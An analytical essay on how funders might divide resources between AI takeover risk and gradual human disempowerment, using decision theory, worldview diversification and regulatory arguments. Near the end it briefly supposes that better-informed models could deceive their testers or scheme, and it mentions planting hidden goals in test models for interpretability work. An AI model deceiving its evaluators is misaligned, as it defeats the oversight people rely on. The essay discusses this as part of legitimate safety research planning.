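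Wiblin and Duvenaud disagree about whether competition will last. Duvenaud suspects it will, because every empire has eventually fallen, and even the human body can't stop some of its cells from turning into cancer. Wiblin expects either that one group will take over completely or that rivals will negotiate a division of the resources in space, since they can see that the alternative is destruction. He points out that the world's many independent political units have gradually merged as travel and communication improved. Duvenaud replies that nobody steers the resulting global culture, and he warns against taking his own answer very seriously.

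Wiblin assigns a higher probability than Duvenaud to a lasting order that can restrain competition. If Duvenaud raised his estimate to match, he would worry less about competition replacing humanity and more about a permanent government with the wrong values. He might leave his total for accumulative risk unchanged and still want to fund different projects. The priority would be to influence the design of a world government and leave room for people to live differently, whereas if competition is going to continue, the priority is to slow it down and protect the human values that don't help anyone win.

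## What should be done if the inputs stay in dispute?

Some of these disagreements won't be settled before funders have to spend the money. Even staff at the same foundation may disagree widely about the probabilities. Decision theory has rules for choosing without agreed probabilities, and philanthropists have also worked out some practical arrangements.

### Choosing without probabilities

Suppose a funder has 100 units of effort, and progress against a danger is the square root of the effort spent on it. Only one of the two dangers is real, and nobody knows which.

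| Effort on decisive/accumulative risk | Progress if the decisive danger is real | Progress if the accumulative danger is real | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 80/20 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 50/50 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 2.9 |
| 20/80 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 0/100 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Under the maximin rule, a funder chooses the option whose worst result is best. Here that is the even split, which guarantees about 7 units of progress. A funder who follows the minimax regret rule compares each result with the 10 units they could have achieved by knowing the truth, and chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. This is also the even split, which never falls short by more than 2.9 units.

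The two rules agree only because the example is symmetrical. Suppose work on accumulative risk is half as effective, so 100 units achieve 5 instead of 10.

| Rule | Split | Progress if the decisive danger is real | Progress if the accumulative danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 20/80 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Minimax regret | 64/36 | 8 | 3 |
| Expected value, with equal credences | 80/20 | 8.9 | 2.2 |

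The maximin funder now puts most of the money into the less effective work, because the worst result would otherwise occur there. The minimax regret funder accepts that less can be achieved against accumulative risk and falls 2 units short of the best possible result in either case. That seems much more sensible and is one reason to prefer minimax regret.

Neither rule depends on diminishing returns. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, imagines a disease that infects everyone and kills anyone who goes without effective treatment. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment saves either the whole community or nobody, while one that gives each treatment to half the people is certain to save half. Manski thinks reasonable people could argue for either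 policy. The case for splitting is stronger if the disease comes in two waves, because the agency can learn from the first which treatment to use in the second.

*Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski, 2008) shows that when the best policy is uncertain, a planner who follows minimax regret will use some of each option, unless there are large fixed costs or the planner objects in principle to treating people differently. The fixed-cost exception matters here because a treaty campaign that achieves nothing below $30 million can make an even split wasteful under this rule too.

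Critics object that these rules ignore evidence about which danger is more likely. In the symmetrical example, a funder who followed either rule strictly would split the money evenly even with a 99% credence in the decisive danger. At 60% credence, the best split would be 69/31, and an even split would lose only 2% of the expected progress. The loss would rise to 14% at 80% credence and 29% at 99%.

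Maximin can also make a funder ignore research results. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) considers choices where even unlimited data wouldn't show exactly how well a new policy works. A planner who follows maximin then keeps the status quo whatever the data show, because the data never exclude the worst case. A pilot study on gradual disempowerment would be a waste of money for such a funder.

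An even split also depends on how people count the options. According to *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, which summarises research on investment, dividing money equally is close to the best maximin choice when all the options are highly and similarly uncertain. But if a foundation divides its money equally among takeover, AI-assisted coups and gradual disempowerment, accumulative risk gets a third, and if it replaces coups with Kasirzadeh's perfect storm, accumulative risk gets two-thirds.

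Staff who can't agree on an exact probability may still agree on a range. If everyone in the symmetrical example puts the chance that the decisive danger is the real one between 60% and 90%, the funder can look for a split whose expected progress stays close to the best available at every probability in that range. A split of about 89/11 is never more than a quarter of a unit below the best. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, likewise combines minimax regret with whatever limits the evidence can credibly establish.

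### A separate budget for each view

Large philanthropists have a different solution, called worldview diversification. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines a worldview as a set of beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving and are highly debatable, perhaps impossible to evaluate. A foundation that finds several worldviews highly plausible puts substantial money behind each instead of funding only its best guess.

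Part of the argument is ordinary expected value with diminishing returns. Karnofsky guesses that, in causes such as AI risk, ten times as much money might accomplish only twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget achieves 5 units if spent on the best one and 1 unit if spent on any of the others. Spending the whole budget on the best one then achieves 10 units, while dividing it equally achieves 5 + 9 = 14.

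He also argues from fairness. People with different values who don't yet know which of them will become rich might agree that whoever does will spend some money on the causes that matter most to the others. The rich person would lose perhaps half of what they could have achieved by their own standards, while everyone else would gain far more.

In practice, worldview diversification doesn't determine how a funder should divide money between AI takeover and gradual disempowerment. Coefficient Giving's current *Worldview Diversification* page lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. Both AI dangers fall under global catastrophic risk. The foundation considers moral disagreement the best reason for separate budgets, because there may be no common scale for comparing, say, the suffering of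 chickens with the survival of humanity. People who disagree about the two AI dangers mostly share a scale and disagree about facts, since both sides want humanity to keep its future. David Duvenaud's doubts about the value of a future without humans are an exception. Another is disagreement over what counts as evidence, because an engineer may distrust any argument that can't be tested on a model.

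Someone also has to decide how much money each view gets, and that decision depends on the same disputed judgements. In 2018, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) described an equal division between two worldviews as "a blunt and unprincipled approach to uncertainty", though a useful starting point. It planned to have interested staff fill in their own estimates, discuss the differences and take medians, with the funders making the final decision.

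*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere, 2023) explains a further problem with fixed budgets. Suppose a foundation gives each AI danger a fixed annual budget. This year, the accumulative-risk team must reject a $1 million project that would do 3 units of good, while the weakest $1 million project the decisive-risk team funds does only 1. Next year the positions are reversed. If the first team borrowed $1 million from the second this year and repaid it next year, each would end up 2 units ahead by its own standards. The trade works even if nobody can compare one team's units with the other's.

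Sempere regards such trades as a patch, because the price would depend on which team negotiates better. Sempere would rather estimate the relative value of projects in different areas directly, but people can't agree on such estimates here, and Sempere admits they are very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future. Trades are therefore worth having in the meantime. Loans between teams working on the two dangers would need a board to enforce them, because a team that had borrowed money to prevent a takeover would be tempted to see a new emergency whenever the debt came due.

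### Four ways to survive, and a danger they miss

In an exchange in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider how humanity might survive instead of how it might perish. They describe four "survival stories", each of which requires different work.

| Survival story | What happens | What it suggests doing |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Science never produces extremely powerful AI | Work on less dramatic harms, such as misinformation |
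| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research towards such AI | Use accidents to build support for a ban |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that let humanity live | Research alignment and treat AI systems well |
| Oversight | People detect and disable dangerous systems | Build better tools for detection and shutdown |

The four stories of how humanity could survive can be treated as layers of protection. The probability of destruction is then the product of each layer's probability of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives every layer a 50% chance of working gets 0.5⁴, or about 6%. An optimist who gives each layer a 90% chance gets 0.01%, and a pessimist who gives each a 10% chance gets about 66%. The pessimist's probability of failure is nine times the optimist's at each layer, so their totals differ by a factor of more than 6,500.

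That enormous gap matters less for dividing a budget than it seems. A project that cuts any one layer's chance of failure by a tenth also cuts the total risk by a tenth, whatever the other probabilities are. People who disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe could still agree on which projects reduce a layer's chance of failure most cheaply.

Cappelen and colleagues set aside how the destruction happens, whether by weapons, a virus or gradual economic disempowerment. Vredenburgh replies that the difference matters because the layers don't protect equally well against decisive and accumulative risk. A technical plateau doesn't protect against a danger that comes from ordinary AI spreading through many connected institutions. Misinformation and dependence on AI, which Cappelen and colleagues treat as the lesser harms that remain after a plateau, could add up, with other harms, to a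 catastrophe.

Vredenburgh also doubts that accidents would prompt a ban in time. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks kept less and less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another. Small failures therefore didn't lead to stricter rules, and the system looked sound until it was close to collapse. After the crisis, central banks used stress tests much more, to estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh wants similar tests of how vulnerable societies are to AI.

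If the model is corrected so that a technical plateau offers no protection against accumulative risk, the person who gave every layer a 50% chance has three layers left and a 12.5% probability that humanity is destroyed. If that person also lowers the chance of a ban to, say, 20%, the probability of destruction rises to 20%. This probably overstates the danger, because the model assumes that humanity is destroyed whenever every layer fails, and a gradual decline could stop partway. Cappelen and colleagues also define catastrophe more narrowly. They don't count a future in which AI holds political power but people still run their own lives, which Kulveit and colleagues might well count.

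The two papers also have different implications for regulation. Cappelen and colleagues point out that safety work that prevents an accident may also prevent the ban the accident would have inspired. People who hope for a ban may therefore have reason to prefer rules that make companies pay for damage afterwards over rules that require a licence beforehand. If Vredenburgh is right that gradual dangers give no warning of this kind, waiting for an accident is a poor plan against them. Vredenburgh also objects that a regulator who keeps safety rules weak in the hope that an accident will rally the public is using the victims as a means to an end.

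### Precaution, one decision at a time

Many people respond to a disputed danger with the precautionary principle, which roughly forbids policies that carry a high enough chance of very serious harm. Unlike maximin, it gives some weight to likelihood. But Vredenburgh, drawing on the philosopher Johanna Thoma, argues that the answer depends on how many decisions people judge together.

Suppose a government forbids anything with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and firms want to introduce 1,000 AI systems, each of which independently adds a 0.01% chance. Officials who judged the systems one at a time would approve them all. Together the systems carry a risk of about 9.5%, so officials who judged them as a group would reject them. The rule doesn't determine which method is correct. Vredenburgh thinks this problem is more obvious for accumulative risk, but it also arises if each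 slightly more capable model adds a little to the risk of takeover. Given how politicians have handled climate change, she doubts that they will judge such risks as a group.

However, a legislature can choose the wider view in advance. European Union rules on environmental assessment already require developers to consider a project's effects together with those of other projects. A law on AI could similarly set limits for a whole sector, such as a cap on the share of a country's hospitals that may depend on one company's model.

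The precautionary principle is less useful for dividing a budget. Anyone who takes both dangers seriously will think both are likely enough to require precaution, and the principle provides no way to rank them.

### Different answers for different actors

Much advice about the split is meant for one kind of decision-maker. Karnofsky recommends worldview diversification to relatively large funders, but not to someone who gives $100 or even $100,000 a year. Coefficient Giving also says smaller donors can reasonably focus on one area.

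A very large funder largely shapes the field, so it should plan total spending across the field and not just its own grants. If it ignores accumulative risk, few people will be able to make a career of working on it. The funder can start with a small team. Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one full-time staff member on a cause, supported by one to three colleagues who know enough to give informed feedback, and expected rapidly diminishing returns from adding more people. Such a team also lets the funder expand quickly if the evidence changes.

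A small funder should apply whichever rule it prefers to the field's total spending, which usually means not splitting its own money. Suppose others already spend 95 units on decisive risk and 5 on accumulative risk, and a cautious donor who follows maximin has 10 units to give. In the square-root example, worst-case progress is 2.2 before the gift. Giving all 10 units to accumulative-risk work raises it to 3.9, while splitting them evenly raises it only to 3.2.

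Unlike foundations and laboratories, governments can run Vredenburgh's stress tests, require companies to report how many decisions AI makes, and make hospitals and power companies show that they could operate for a week without their main AI supplier. These measures cost little compared with what governments already spend on the institutions involved. They would be useful even if the existential danger turned out to be imaginary, because AI suppliers can fail for ordinary reasons. A government therefore has reason to do more about accumulative risk than its estimate of the catastrophe alone would justify. To reduce decisive risk, the United States can regulate companies that build the most capable models, while most countries can only test those models, fund research and negotiate.

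An individual choosing a career is more like a patient with x-pox, who has to take one treatment or the other. Skills can easily outweigh the general ranking. Suppose the next average recruit would do 2.5 times as much good in accumulative-risk work, as in the earlier example where that work was a tenth as tractable but far more neglected. A machine learning engineer who is five times as productive in alignment research as in accumulative-risk work such as political economy should still choose alignment, because she would do twice as much good there. For a historian of labour movements, skills and neglect probably both favour accumulative-risk work. If people follow their skills, the field will cover both kinds of work.

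### Should everyone start with shared work?

People who can't agree on which danger is real may still agree to fund work that reduces both. In the square-root example, suppose each unit of shared work counts as 0.6 units of specialised work against each danger. Spending all 100 units on shared work is then equivalent to spending 60 on each danger, which achieves 7.7 units of progress whichever is real, compared with 7.1 from an even split. Shared work does better than an even split whenever it is more than 50% as effective as specialised work, because an even split puts half the effort on each danger.

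Shared work has the largest advantage when the probabilities are most in dispute. In that case, it raises guaranteed progress by about 10%. A funder who is 80% confident that the danger is decisive would do best by spending about 79 units on decisive-risk work and 21 on shared work, but would expect only about 1.5% more progress than from specialised work alone.

The objection is that work designed to serve two aims may serve neither well. If shared projects are only 40% as effective against each danger, spending everything on them achieves 6.3 units, which is worse than the even split. Some projects that look shared may even help with one danger and make the other worse. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, give an example involving gradual disempowerment. Chatbots that flatter their users can isolate them in false beliefs,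 so someone worried about the loss of human influence might train models to contradict users more often, for example by giving the models better access to the facts. But a model that knows more about its situation may also be better at deceiving the people who test it, which could make a takeover easier. A company whose model overrules its users' beliefs also gains power over them.

Jha and colleagues accept that some projects help with several aims at once, such as filtering harmful material out of training data. They are less sure about outside evaluation of models, another common example, because an evaluator can easily test for the wrong thing. A team that checks whether a model can copy itself to another computer learns little about whether the model treats different groups fairly. They report finding no published argument that the different aims of alignment broadly support one another.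 Their own case rests on concepts and examples, so it shows that conflicts are possible but not how common they are. They suggest measuring this, for instance by checking whether training that reduces a model's factual errors also makes it better at scheming.

A funder can guard against weak projects that claim to address both sudden and gradual catastrophe by asking applicants to promise a separate result for each danger, and having different specialists judge each one. For example, an interpretability team might promise to detect a hidden goal planted in a test model, and to help officials find out why a benefits system rejected a claim. If only one promise is credible, the funder should compare the project with work that addresses only that danger.

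Starting with shared work could also delay tasks that can't wait, such as recording how much decision-making people do now. Few shared projects would produce that record, so after five years of funding only shared work, researchers could still be having the same argument about accumulative risk with little new evidence.
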